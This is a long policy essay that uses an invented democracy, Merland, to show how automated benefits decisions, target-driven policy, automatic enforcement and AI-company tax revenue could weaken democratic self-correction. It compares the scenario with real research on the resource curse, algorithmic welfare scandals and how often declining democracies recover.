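Merland is an invented parliamentary democracy of ten million people, and every event and number in this scenario is made up. Novelists have mostly skipped the years in which a country hands its decisions to machines, so this scenario goes through them one law at a time to show which later events would depend on which earlier choices.

In late 2026, AI agents can do most of the reading, checking and letter-writing in a benefits office. They can also help the people who get the letters. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes an experiment with about 3,000 people in which researching political questions with AI improved their knowledge roughly as much as ordinary web searches did.

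In 2027 Merland has a 200-seat parliament, coalition governments, independent courts and a free press, and no neighbour threatens it. The state makes 4 million individual decisions a year about benefits, permits and tax refunds, and employs 9,000 caseworkers to make them. Taxes on wages and purchases bring in 80 percent of its revenue, and taxes on AI companies bring in 2 percent. Nobody in Merland is plotting to seize power. Over the next eighteen years its parliament takes four steps, all of them lawful and popular.

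### Automated casework, from 2028

Claimants wait ten weeks for a decision, and caseworkers get 4 percent of decisions wrong. Every large party votes to let software decide instead. The wait falls to a few minutes, the error rate falls to 2 percent, and the agency stops replacing caseworkers who retire.

The scenarios diverge on whether people can appeal to a human official who can overrule the software. Merland could easily afford this. At a 2 percent error rate, 80,000 decisions a year are wrong. If one in ten of the people affected appeals, that makes 8,000 appeals. If one in fifty of the people who receive correct decisions also appeals, that adds about 78,000. At three hours each, these appeals would occupy about 160 full-time officials. Keeping those officials skilled would be harder because software makes the initial decisions, so they would have to decide some ordinary claims from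 scratch for practice.

The cheaper choice is a second program that settles complaints one at a time. If it settles 90 percent of the justified ones, a year looks like this:

| Stage | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Software decides | 4,000,000 |
| The decision is wrong | 80,000 |
| The person affected complains | 8,000 |
| Software settles the complaint | 7,200 |
| The complaint reaches a court, a legislator or the press | 800 |

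This is good for the 7,200 people who get their money within days, and it would be cruel to make them wait months for a hearing just so that parliament might learn something. But nobody complains about 72,000 of the errors, and people outside the agency hear about one error in a hundred.

They could also overestimate how much the software has improved things. Caseworkers made 160,000 errors a year, which led to 16,000 complaints. If the caseworkers settled half of those complaints, 8,000 reached outsiders. Errors have therefore fallen by half while complaints reaching outsiders have fallen by 90 percent, and a minister could accurately quote the second figure to parliament.

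The bigger loss is that nobody notices when many errors have the same cause. Suppose 20,000 of them occur because the software counts some income twice for people with two part-time jobs. If 2,000 of these people complain, the software settles 1,800 complaints and 200 reach outsiders. Even if all 200 people wrote to members of parliament, each member would get about one letter, which would look like bad luck. Merland's numbers are invented, but a capable administration could keep its failures out of sight in this way, and Niu suspects that real ones do.

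Publishing totals would change this without slowing anybody's refund. If the agency had to publish the number of complaints by cause, including those it settled, outsiders would see 8,000 complaints instead of 800, and 2,000 of them would be about part-time jobs. An independent auditor could learn more by rechecking 5,000 decisions chosen at random. The auditor would find about 100 errors, about 25 of them involving part-time jobs, and could estimate the national total at roughly 64,000 to 96,000 errors. At three hours a case, the audit would take nine or ten people a year. It would work only if the auditor could tell what the right decision was, which is harder with a learned model than with written rules.

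### Policy adjusted to targets, from 2031

When a recession begins in 2031, parliament lets software adjust benefit rates, fees and grants every month to meet targets for child poverty, employment and spending. Payments rise within weeks, and the governing parties gain seats at the next election.

An indexed pension follows one published statistic. Merland's software has to trade several goals off against each other. Say it has two ways to spend the same money. A larger child allowance would cut child poverty by 0.6 percentage points but also cut employment by 0.3. A nursery subsidy would cut child poverty by 0.2 points and leave employment unchanged. If w is the weight on poverty and 1 − w is the weight on employment, the two options score

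allowance = 0.6w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.9w − 0.3

nursery subsidy = 0.2w

The allowance scores higher when the weight w is above about 0.43, so the software picks the nurseries at 0.4 and the allowance at 0.5. Parties have fought elections over choices like this one, but in Merland the choice now depends on a number that most voters have never heard of.

Merland's future therefore also depends on whether parliament can inspect the targets and weights and change them. Members would also need to run the software with other weights to see who would gain and lose. Otherwise, they would be voting for a weight of 0.5 without knowing what it did.

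They would also have to notice what happens to services that have no target. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* attributes disempowerment to institutions that attend to visible crises and neglect less visible structural risks. Nobody in Merland has set a target for rural buses. The software trims their grants slightly most months, and no single cut is large enough to make the news.

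### Automated enforcement, from 2034

By 2034 voters are angry about tax fraud and illegal rents, so parliament lets software match bank, property and vehicle records to find offenders. Fraud falls by a third.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examines several real systems, including Flock Safety's number-plate readers and police vans with facial recognition, and finds that their adopters often justified them with similar promises of efficiency, modernisation and public safety. It argues that such systems can gradually enable authoritarian practices inside democratic institutions, and that private companies are often involved. Merland has no authoritarian government to exploit its system, so the danger there is different.

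The key question in Merland is whether the state enforces its rules with fines or with technoregulation. A landlord fined for charging more than the rent cap can tell a judge that the property register has the flat's size wrong. Under technoregulation, the official register of leases rejects any rent above the cap, much as a speed limiter keeps a car from speeding, so no judge hears the case. Most tenants would prefer this, and for rent caps they may well be right. But if parliament enforces 300 rules this way, judges will rarely hear disputes about any of them.

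### Revenue from AI companies, from 2038

This step requires AI to replace a large share of paid work, while the earlier steps require little more than the AI of 2026. In Merland, wages fall from 60 percent of national income to 20 percent by 2045.

That would force any government to look for money elsewhere. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national income:

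(1 − a) / (1 + e(1 − a))

where a is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and e measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If e is 0.5, the ceiling is 46 percent when wages make up 60 percent of income, and 18 percent when they make up 20 percent. Real governments collect far less than the ceiling, but they would feel it coming down.

Merland taxes AI companies instead. By 2045, six of them pay 60 percent of its revenue, and parliament abolishes income tax for most people, who welcome the change. The branch point is whether the state still needs broad taxation. If it doesn't, it loses one of the reasons Kulveit and colleagues give for states looking after their people.

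### What oil money does to democracies

Oil-dependent states are the closest thing to a test of this argument. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) concludes that it does, and finds at least some support for three explanations. First, governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours. Second, they can pay for stronger security forces. Third, growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that tend to lead to democracy.

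Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparing oil states with other states proves little, because they differ in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that their result held only up to the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. Their explanation is that foreign companies kept most of the oil profits until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. This is a good answer to Haber and Menaldo, because oil can't make a government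 less dependent on taxes until the government gets the money. It also means that AI profits would matter most once the state could collect them.

Later work mostly supports Ross, with limits. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) cites a statistical summary of 29 studies that found that oil has a negative effect on democracy. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) found that 33 of 36 countries whose production had peaked were more democratic ten years later. That figure overstates the support for the theory, since much of the world was becoming more democratic in those decades. Measured against the trend among these countries, the gain after fifteen years was about 9 points on a 100-point scale, which is still substantial. But Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think that any curse is mostly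 confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped some democracies elsewhere become established.

*The Political Resource Curse*, by Wiens, Poast and Clark, used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. It found that greater dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic, but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. The second finding is the most relevant to Merland, which is already a democracy. Norway and Canada, for example, had strong institutions before they had much oil money, so their citizens could watch how the government spent it. Guyana, which began pumping large amounts of oil only recently, also seems to fit. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, attributes the weakness of Guyana's democracy to winner-take-all elections and ethnic division, and finds that oil has not driven its recent backsliding.

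This is fairly good evidence that AI revenue alone would not turn Merland into a dictatorship, but much weaker evidence that Merland would not hollow out. Wiens and colleagues classify each country in each year as a democracy or an autocracy, and a state whose elections had stopped mattering would still count as a democracy. Oil states also need their own people, or foreign workers, as teachers, soldiers and police, and Norway still taxes its citizens heavily. A Merland that needed neither people's work nor their taxes would be unlike any country in these data.

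### Would a token tax help?

AI companies measure and bill the use of language models in tokens, which are small pieces of text, often parts of words. Irwin, Wu and Barez propose taxing tokens at the point of sale. Under a 10 percent tax, an AI company would owe the government ten cents on $1 of use. The tax would apply only to final customers' use, so a chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt. Small AI companies would also be exempt.

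The tax appeals to Merland mainly because the money would go to the country where people used the AI, even if the data centre was abroad. The main difficulty is counting tokens, because AI companies could report too few. Irwin and colleagues want cloud computing companies to check the numbers from outside. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate based on average use of that kind of model, and as a last resort auditors would look inside the system. They admit that nobody has yet worked out the first two methods, and that a company running an open model on its own machines could avoid the tax. Powerful countries might also retaliate, as the United States threatened to do over European taxes on digital services, though a group of countries acting together would be harder to pressure.

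A token tax would fill the treasury, and in 2030 it would also mostly keep the state dependent on its citizens. It would work like a sales tax, so revenue would fall if people had less to spend. By 2045, many people in Merland live on payments from the state, and taxing what they spend only returns some of the state's own money. Irwin and colleagues sensibly want governments to legislate before they lose the incentive to look after their people, but a tax passed in time could still leave citizens with little leverage later.

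Merland could instead pay the AI revenue out to everyone in equal shares and then tax some of it back, as economists have suggested for oil states. People would notice every increase in a tax on money they had already received. They still couldn't threaten to stop working, but they would have a reason to watch the budget.

### Three paths

Four branch points with two answers each give sixteen possible Merlands. These three differ mainly in when parliament learns that something is wrong.

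| Branch point | Early correction | Correction after serious harm | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people appeal to a human who can overrule? | From 2028 | From 2037 | No |
| Can parliament inspect and change the targets? | From 2031 | From 2038 | On paper, but it can't test the effects |
| Fines or technoregulation? | Mostly fines | Mostly technoregulation until 2038 | Mostly technoregulation |
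| Does the state need broad taxation? | Yes | Yes | No |

**Early correction.** The 2028 law includes human appeals and a yearly random audit, because a small coalition party insists on them. The 2030 audit finds the double-counting of part-time income. After newspapers report that it affects about 20,000 people a year, the agency corrects the rule in five months and pays the money back.

The episode makes members of parliament suspicious, and when the target law comes up in 2031, they demand the right to run the software themselves. The 2033 election is partly about the weight on child poverty. The opposition wins and raises the weight from 0.4 to 0.5, and families get the larger allowance. Parliament keeps fines for most rules and refuses to abolish income tax, even though a neighbouring country abolishes its own and some companies move there. In 2045 Merland is highly automated and a little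 poorer than it could have been, but its elections still decide a good deal.

**Correction after serious harm.** In this scenario, the 2028 law provides for neither human appeals nor an audit. The double-counting continues for seven years and produces about 140,000 wrong decisions. Software corrects 12,600 of them after complaints, and 1,400 complaints reach someone outside the agency. A few journalists write about individual cases, but the agency corrects each case before the story appears.

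In January 2036 the agency uses the same calculation for housing support, and 60,000 tenants lose their payments on the same morning. Their landlords, some of whom sit in parliament, lose rent too. The agency restores the payments within three weeks because it still has December's list and 700 caseworkers who know the rules. The government loses the election that autumn. An inquiry then uncovers the seven years of errors. Parliament introduces human appeals and audits, gains access to the targets, and replaces many of the automatic blocks with fines. Compensating the part-time workers takes until 2043 because somebody has to reopen every file.

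This correction depended a lot on luck. The damage was sudden, it affected influential people, and it came while the agency still had experienced staff and the state still needed income tax. If the same damage had happened in 2044, Merland might have had only fifty caseworkers left and far less reason to act quickly.

**No correction.** Everything is the same until late 2035, when engineers test the housing system, find the fault and fix it everywhere before release, so there is no scandal. The software improves over the next few years until only 0.5 percent of its decisions are wrong. Visible complaints almost vanish, and parliament abolishes the ombudsman's office as a waste of money.

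In 2042 a new party wins the election. It promises to bring back rural buses, raise disability payments by 20 percent, and pay for both with higher taxes on AI companies. The finance ministry's software forecasts that two of the six companies would leave and take 15 percent of revenue with them. The forecast may be right, but the minister has no way to check it, because the ministry no longer has economists and the opposition uses the same software.

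Parliament raises disability payments, but the software still has to meet its spending target, so it tightens the medical assessments, and total spending on disabled people ends up 1 percent higher. The buses do not come back. A different election result in 2042 would have changed about 1 percent of state spending by 2045. No one has broken a law, and most people live comfortably.

Merland's decisions follow the rules and targets almost perfectly, but voters can no longer change those decisions. An audit of errors checks only whether the rules and targets are followed, so it would not have helped here, although it is decisive on the other two paths. A yearly report on what happened to each change parliament ordered, including whether the software had offset it somewhere else, would have given a better warning.

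The least plausible step on this path is the new party giving up. Parliament could repeal the spending target in an afternoon, and a committed party could hire economists, accept some lost revenue and spend four years rebuilding the ministry. The path therefore depends on most voters being comfortable enough not to demand these changes, election after election. That is possible, but Merland's disabled people and villagers have friends and relatives who vote and may demand them.

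### Other published scenarios

The most direct challenge to this path is Page's hopeful scenario, in which citizens' own AI agents check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' past statements. Activists in Brazil launched a similar project in 2016, whose software, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. The hope depends on agents serving their users and on AI companies having little power to slant the answers. In Merland, such agents would probably have found the double-counting by comparing thousands of people's letters. They would do less about the 2042 government, because the politicians they watched would have little control to misuse.

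Page also describes a bad scenario, in which AI does for a dictatorship what the Stasi did for East Germany. The Stasi had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for about 16 million people. At that rate Merland would need 175,000 people to watch the rest, and any of them might refuse. AI could watch the population without them. But in Merland's no-correction path the state doesn't need to frighten anyone, because nobody threatens it.

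Rose Hadshar, in the interview with Qureshi, describes an American future much more like Merland's. Elections continue, but biased AI from big technology companies helps small groups in the parties choose the candidates. Hardly anyone has a job, and the candidate who offers the best handouts wins. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Hadshar's oligarchs know what they are doing, and she thinks deliberate efforts to gain power are the more likely danger. Peterson's model also depends on someone seeking power, in that case an autocrat, while the Merland scenario includes no such person. If Hadshar and Peterson are right, the scenario assumes too little bad intent, and somebody would take advantage of Merland's weakening government long before 2045.

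The scenarios also differ in how capable AI has to become. Hadshar said in December 2025 that she would not worry about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving, since her scenario depends on machines doing nearly all human work. Merland loses track of its errors while using software that already exists, although its citizens lose their economic leverage only later. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, argues that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would by default end liberal democracy, and that people would keep their freedoms only if whoever controlled it let them. On that view, even Merland's early correction is temporary, because an appeals office can't restrain someone with overwhelming power. Dickens sketches a gradual way to keep that power balanced, but warns that spreading powerful AI widely also makes catastrophic competition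 more likely, and would rather pause its development.

In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Sorota describes a more immediate choice. People can go on deferring to systems they don't understand, so that elections only change the committee supervising them, or they can design every major system so that people can take part and object. The second option makes decisions slower and sometimes causes gridlock. Sorota's example is vTaiwan, an online platform that uses machine learning to show where thousands of commenters agree and disagree. This option is close to Merland's early path, but it relies more on civic habits and less on the state's need for taxes. Sorota also insists that explaining a decision doesn't make it less imposed, a point that applies to Merland's disabled claimants.

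More participation can also fail to protect democracy. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, describes campaigners who use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters, and worries that this undermines democracy. Merland's scenarios assume that too few complaints get through. With cheap AI, a parliament could instead receive a million well-written petitions and not know how many real people supported them. Random audits would hold up better than counts of complaints because the auditor draws the sample, so nobody else can flood it.

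*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario that exposes a gap in those audits. In it, AI agents in the welfare system interact to produce "implicit social scoring", which no one could predict from any single agent. An auditor who checked Merland's benefits, permits and tax refunds separately might find every decision correct and miss that the same few thousand people kept losing. To catch this, the auditor would have to follow a sample of people through all the agencies.

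*AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a truly post-human bureaucracy. This casts doubt on the whole premise of the late stages. If the essay is right, Merland in 2045 would still have plenty of officials who could stall, leak or explain to a new minister how things really worked, and the party that won in 2042 could have asked such officials for help.

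## What made correction possible in the cases, and what blocked it

Merland's late correction took a lot of luck, but real governments have corrected themselves under various conditions. The table compares six cases from earlier sections and a new one, Michigan's MiDAS. The state's unemployment agency began using this software in 2013. It could label a claimant a fraudster without human involvement and demand repayment plus a large penalty. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, reports that it falsely accused about 40,000 people.

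| Case | Who was harmed | Could they find one another? | Who took it up | Did a rival party gain? | Could the old procedure return? | Time to correction | What law changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 80 km/h limit | Rural drivers | Yes | Parliament, then local councils | Unclear | Yes | 18 months | Departments may restore 90 km/h |
| Houston, red-light cameras | Fined drivers | Yes | Voters, then the city council | No | Yes | About 5 years | Texas banned the cameras in 2019 |
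| Australia, Robodebt | Benefit recipients | Hardly | Federal Court | Yes, but after the scheme ended | Yes | Over 4 years | Rules on Cabinet proposals and the Ombudsman |
| Netherlands, childcare benefits | Parents | A few hundred could | Press, two MPs, then the top court | Not at the next election | Yes for the rule, no for the files | Over 10 years | New reading of the law in 2019, hardship clause in 2020 |
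| England, exam grades | Students | Yes | Ministers, under pressure from MPs and protesters | No | Yes | 4 days | None on algorithms |
| Estonia, number-plate cameras | Drivers, mostly unaware | No | Press and chancellor of justice | No | Yes | Weeks, once the press asked | New law on the cameras in 2025 |
| Michigan, MiDAS | Unemployed people | With difficulty | Courts and legislature | Unclear | Not fully | About 2 years | State law amended in 2017 |

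Except in Estonia, the times run from the start of a policy to its end, and they exclude compensation. France counts as a correction only because the government gave way, since the lower limit seems to have saved lives.

### Conditions that helped, and cases that don't fit

A correction needs somebody to see the pattern and make it public. People who could compare notes, such as the English students, usually did better, but the Eindhoven families could compare notes too and still waited years. Estonian drivers got a new law even though most of them didn't know they had anything to complain about. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms run by governments and companies, and found that complaints settled in private were much less likely to end or fix the system. Oregon's human services department spent four years on a tool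 for screening reports of child abuse, then dropped it two weeks after an Associated Press story.

Publicity has limited effect if nobody can order the government to change. Robodebt continued despite the tribunal's rulings but ended after a challenge in the Federal Court. New York's state comptroller strongly criticised the software that the labour department used to detect unemployment fraud, but had no power to make the department change anything. England is the exception, because ministers gave way before any court had ruled. The Dutch case shows the risk of relying on a single authority, since the Council of State upheld the harsh rule for years.

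Elections did little to stop these systems. Robodebt continued through two elections and ended before Labor won the third. The Dutch governing parties returned to office after their scandal. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) looked at 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. It recorded political intervention as a factor in 8 cases, compared with 19 for legal action and 24 for critical reporting. Houston's voters did get rid of the cameras, but they had a ballot question on that one subject. An opposition party can't campaign on a fault it hasn't heard of, so its victory tends to help later, with inquiries and compensation, as it did in Australia.

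England made its correction quickly in large part because it had a working fallback. A fallback makes quick correction possible, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to act. Robodebt was just as easy to stop, yet it ran for four years.

Suspicion delayed correction in Australia and the Netherlands, where officials treated claimants as probable cheats. But Houston's drivers won even though many of them really had run a red light. There were many of them, they voted, and other drivers could imagine getting the same fine. Robodebt's 433,000 targets were less than 3 percent of Australia's voters, and most other voters never expected to get a debt letter.

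### Stopping, paying and changing the rules

Stopping a system, compensating people and changing the rules for the next system can happen many years apart. Michigan ended the automatic fraud findings in 2015 and amended its law in 2017. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the people accused could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. In 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement, which would be $500 each if divided equally among all 40,000 people accused.

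Stopping is the easiest of the three, because it mostly takes an order. Compensation takes records, staff and a decision about each person, and many organisations never attempt it. In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, organisations that abandoned an algorithm left its past decisions in place. When Arkansas settled a lawsuit over software that had cut disabled people's home care, it paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs and nothing to hundreds of others in the same position. Idaho's settlement went further and let everyone whose care budget the software had cut keep the original amount, but reaching it took lawyers about 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 in expert fees.

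New rules come last, if at all, because hardly anyone in power needs the law to change once a government has switched a system off. Michigan gave up its automatic findings the same year Australia began Robodebt, and Australia still has no general law on automated decisions.

Estonia passed its camera law within months. It probably helped that the minister had turned off the police's access first, so the police could get it back only if parliament wrote rules. In Australia, the agencies lost nothing while parliament waited. A country that wants rules quickly could copy Estonia and keep a system suspended until its legislature acts.

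### The failures nobody has heard of

All these cases became public, so they are a poor guide to how often democratic feedback fails. The table leaves out the best outcomes, where officials notice and fix a fault within a week, and the worst, where nobody ever notices it, because neither becomes a scandal.

Suppose two countries each have 200 harmful systems, of which 20 become scandals and 15 of those 20 are corrected. In the first country, officials quietly fix another 120 and the remaining 60 continue unnoticed, so the state corrects 135 of the 200, or about 68 percent. In the second, officials quietly fix only 30 and 150 continue, so the state corrects 45, or about 23 percent. A researcher who looked only at the scandals would report a 75 percent success rate in both countries.

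Redden and colleagues found their cases by asking experts and searching news stories and government documents, and they point out that without public registers of automated systems it is hard to be certain of any pattern. Johnson and colleagues picked cases with enough public documents to build a timeline. The algorithm was dropped in 24 of their 40 campaigns, but the cases were selected, so this doesn't mean that a new campaign has a 60 percent chance of success. The times in the table are probably too short, since the longest-running failures may not have ended yet.

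A complete register of systems would let auditors choose a random sample before anyone knew which systems had failed. If they examined 60 and found no serious uncorrected fault, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one system in twenty had such a fault. This assumes that they would detect any such fault in the systems they examined.

### Why welfare software drifts towards control

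Dedyaev, at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, asked why some American welfare software ends up helping people while similar software polices them. The July 2026 study follows six systems run by states and counties.

| System | What it does | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Looks for unemployment fraud | An emergency tool from 2020 became permanent, and appeals got harder |
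| Michigan (MiDAS) | Looks for unemployment fraud | Accused people automatically until outsiders forced a change |
| Illinois | Assigns Medicaid patients to health plans | Spread to about 80 percent of the state's Medicaid patients |
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Scores families in child welfare cases | Hardly changed in nine years |
| Washington State | Finds young people leaving foster care who need support | Legislature strengthened its supportive purpose twice |
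| Los Angeles County | Finds people at risk of homelessness and offers help | No move towards control in four years |

Dedyaev used process tracing, which means reconstructing a sequence of events from documents to see whether each step led to the next. Dedyaev scored each system at two or three dates on six points, such as how well appeals worked, whether a human stepped in before or after the software, and who bore the consequences when it wrongly flagged someone. The 52 documents yielded 84 scores. Dedyaev also stated what evidence would have refuted each claim.

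None of the six systems moved from control back towards support in the ordinary course of business. Dedyaev calls this a ratchet and attributes it to what agencies can count. They can easily include money saved and fraud detected in a budget request, but not evictions prevented. New York's labour department publicly claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion of fraud, but could not document the figure when the comptroller asked.

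Five things seem to block the drift. In Los Angeles, the state bears the cost of errors, because the worst error is offering help to someone who didn't need it. Staff there treat the software's output as advice when they decide, no law ties anyone's rights to that output, and outside researchers keep evaluating the programme. The fifth is in Washington, where the law sets a supportive goal. But a law can also make the drift worse. In Illinois, a patient who doesn't choose a health plan within 90 days has to stay in the one the software picked.

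The study is more convincing about how these systems drift than about how hard they are to reverse. It compares one administrative decision to start MiDAS with nine years to undo it. But the automatic findings stopped after about two years, and the nine years run from that point to the compensation settlement. Dedyaev also found no system that managers had turned back by ordinary means. Yet Redden and colleagues found that worries inside government about whether the software worked contributed to half of the 61 cancellations they studied. Of the 31 systems that governments stopped after putting them into use, 13 ended without a government review or a lawsuit, although some of those may have had bad press.

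Another weakness is that one person did all the scoring, and Dedyaev accepts that quiet changes leave fewer documents than public fights. The paper plays down crises as a cause partly by treating the New York and Michigan systems as products of the pandemic, but Michigan's MiDAS started seven years before the pandemic. The contrast between Los Angeles and Michigan also partly reflects the different purposes of their software, since a system that can only be used to offer help was never likely to end up being used to accuse people.

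Even so, a fraud agency could adopt the most important blocker by continuing to pay people until an official had proved the fraud. It would lose some money to real cheats, and it would have a reason to check its software. Both Robodebt and the Dutch benefits system did the opposite. England's grading model also left the people it judged to bear the consequences of its errors, yet it lasted four days. Who bears the consequences is therefore probably a better guide to how much harm a system will do than to how long it will survive.

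### How often declining democracies recover

Research on whole countries covers many more cases. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) counts a decline when a country loses at least 0.1 on an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. Between 1900 and 2019, 96 such declines began in democracies, and 12 were still under way at the end of that period. In 19 of the other 84, or 23 percent, the country avoided a breakdown into autocracy.

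*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) sounds far more hopeful. It reports that 98 of 204 completed democratic declines since 1900 were reversed, or 48 percent. Since the mid-1990s, the share was almost 70 percent (32 of 46).

Both teams used the same index, but Boese and colleagues asked whether a democracy survived its decline, while Nord and colleagues asked whether a substantial recovery began within five years of the decline's end. Nord and colleagues also included autocracies that became harsher and then eased. Only 44 of their 98 turnarounds began in democracies, and in 39 of those 44, democracy broke down first. V-Dem, the Swedish institute that produces the index, combined the two findings in January 2025. About 80 percent of declining democracies break down, and about half of those recover soon afterwards. So out of 100 declining democracies,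 roughly 20 would stay democratic, 40 would lose their democracy and soon regain it, and 40 would lose it for longer.

The 70 percent figure also has a selection problem, because it includes declines that reversed quickly but leaves out the 40 that were still unresolved at the end of 2022.

Recoveries also do not always last. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) found that nearly 90 percent of the countries that had returned to democracy since 1994 failed to hold their regained level for five years. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) uses a stricter test and counts only 4 of 25 backsliding countries since 1990 as having regained their original quality of democracy. Of the four, only Sri Lanka has kept it for more than five years. Yet *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* uses Sri Lanka to show how a former president's loyalists can obstruct reform,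 which suggests how much these judgments depend on the measure.

These percentages don't measure the chance that a democracy hollowed out by automation would recover. The index measures features such as fair elections and free speech, so, as in the oil studies, a hollow state might still count as a democracy. Von Knebel, who cites the one-in-five figure, expects automation to remove many of the reasons rulers had for sharing power. If so, past rates overstate the chance of recovery. On the other hand, a state that hollowed out by accident might have nobody as determined to stop a repair as the leaders who usually drive backsliding and fight to keep their gains.

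Two findings probably do apply to automation. Boese and colleagues found that democracies with strong judicial checks on the executive were more likely to avoid both decline and breakdown. This is only a correlation, but it fits the role courts played in Australia and, eventually, the Netherlands. Timing also matters. V-Dem found that successful recoveries reversed the decline after about six years on average, and that no democracy, with the possible exception of Bolivia, had regained its earlier level after more than a decade of decline. The countries that were easiest to repair would have recovered sooner anyway, so delay may explain less than this suggests. With automation, there is a more direct reason to hurry because experienced staff retire.

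Acting early is hard when each step looks harmless. Somer and McCoy describe how Turkey's government put 26 constitutional amendments to voters as a single package in 2010. Most were popular reforms, but some opened the courts to loyalists. Some democrats voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Merland's voters could have said the same about each of its four laws.

### Signs of backlash and adaptation

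AI became a campaign issue in the US midterm elections of November 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but the publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

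The campaign shows that voters can notice harms from AI and get politicians to talk about them. It provides little evidence about whether voters control the software their government uses, because none of these complaints was about how an agency decides benefits or fines. The result is evidence that American elections can still shift power. Voters replaced the majority in both houses even though V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) had just stopped classifying the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had long held.

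Legislation would be stronger evidence. In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, none of which had become law. Passing one would show that Congress can still restrain a rich industry, but a law aimed at AI companies might not change a state's benefits software.

In a speech on 30 November, published by his office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement that covers human oversight and independent checks, and Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The speech is a sign that the subject has reached the top of a government before a disaster at home forced it there, but it isn't yet a sign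 of control. Burnham was worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, and a promise of human oversight is as easy to satisfy on paper as the European Parliament's resolution. A British law that gave claimants a human hearing, and funded the staff for it, would be a stronger sign of control.

Hiring may therefore be a better sign than speeches of whether an agency can still correct its mistakes. An agency that keeps paying people to decide some cases by hand can still switch its software off, but it may not be willing to, as ministers showed with Robodebt.

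A rise in cancelled systems would be harder to interpret, since it could mean better scrutiny or worse software. A count of the systems that governments stopped before using them would also help. Preemptive bans and moratoriums made up 18 of the 61 cases that Redden and colleagues collected, and many of them covered facial recognition. They suggest that the public sometimes objects before a system is used, at least when people have heard of the technology.

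Australia's plan to resume its automated welfare penalties will be a more specific test of whether the government learned from Robodebt. If the employment department lets independent experts examine the rules first, a lesson from Robodebt will have reached another part of the government. A restart with few complaints would prove very little, since hundreds of thousands of people paid their Robodebts.
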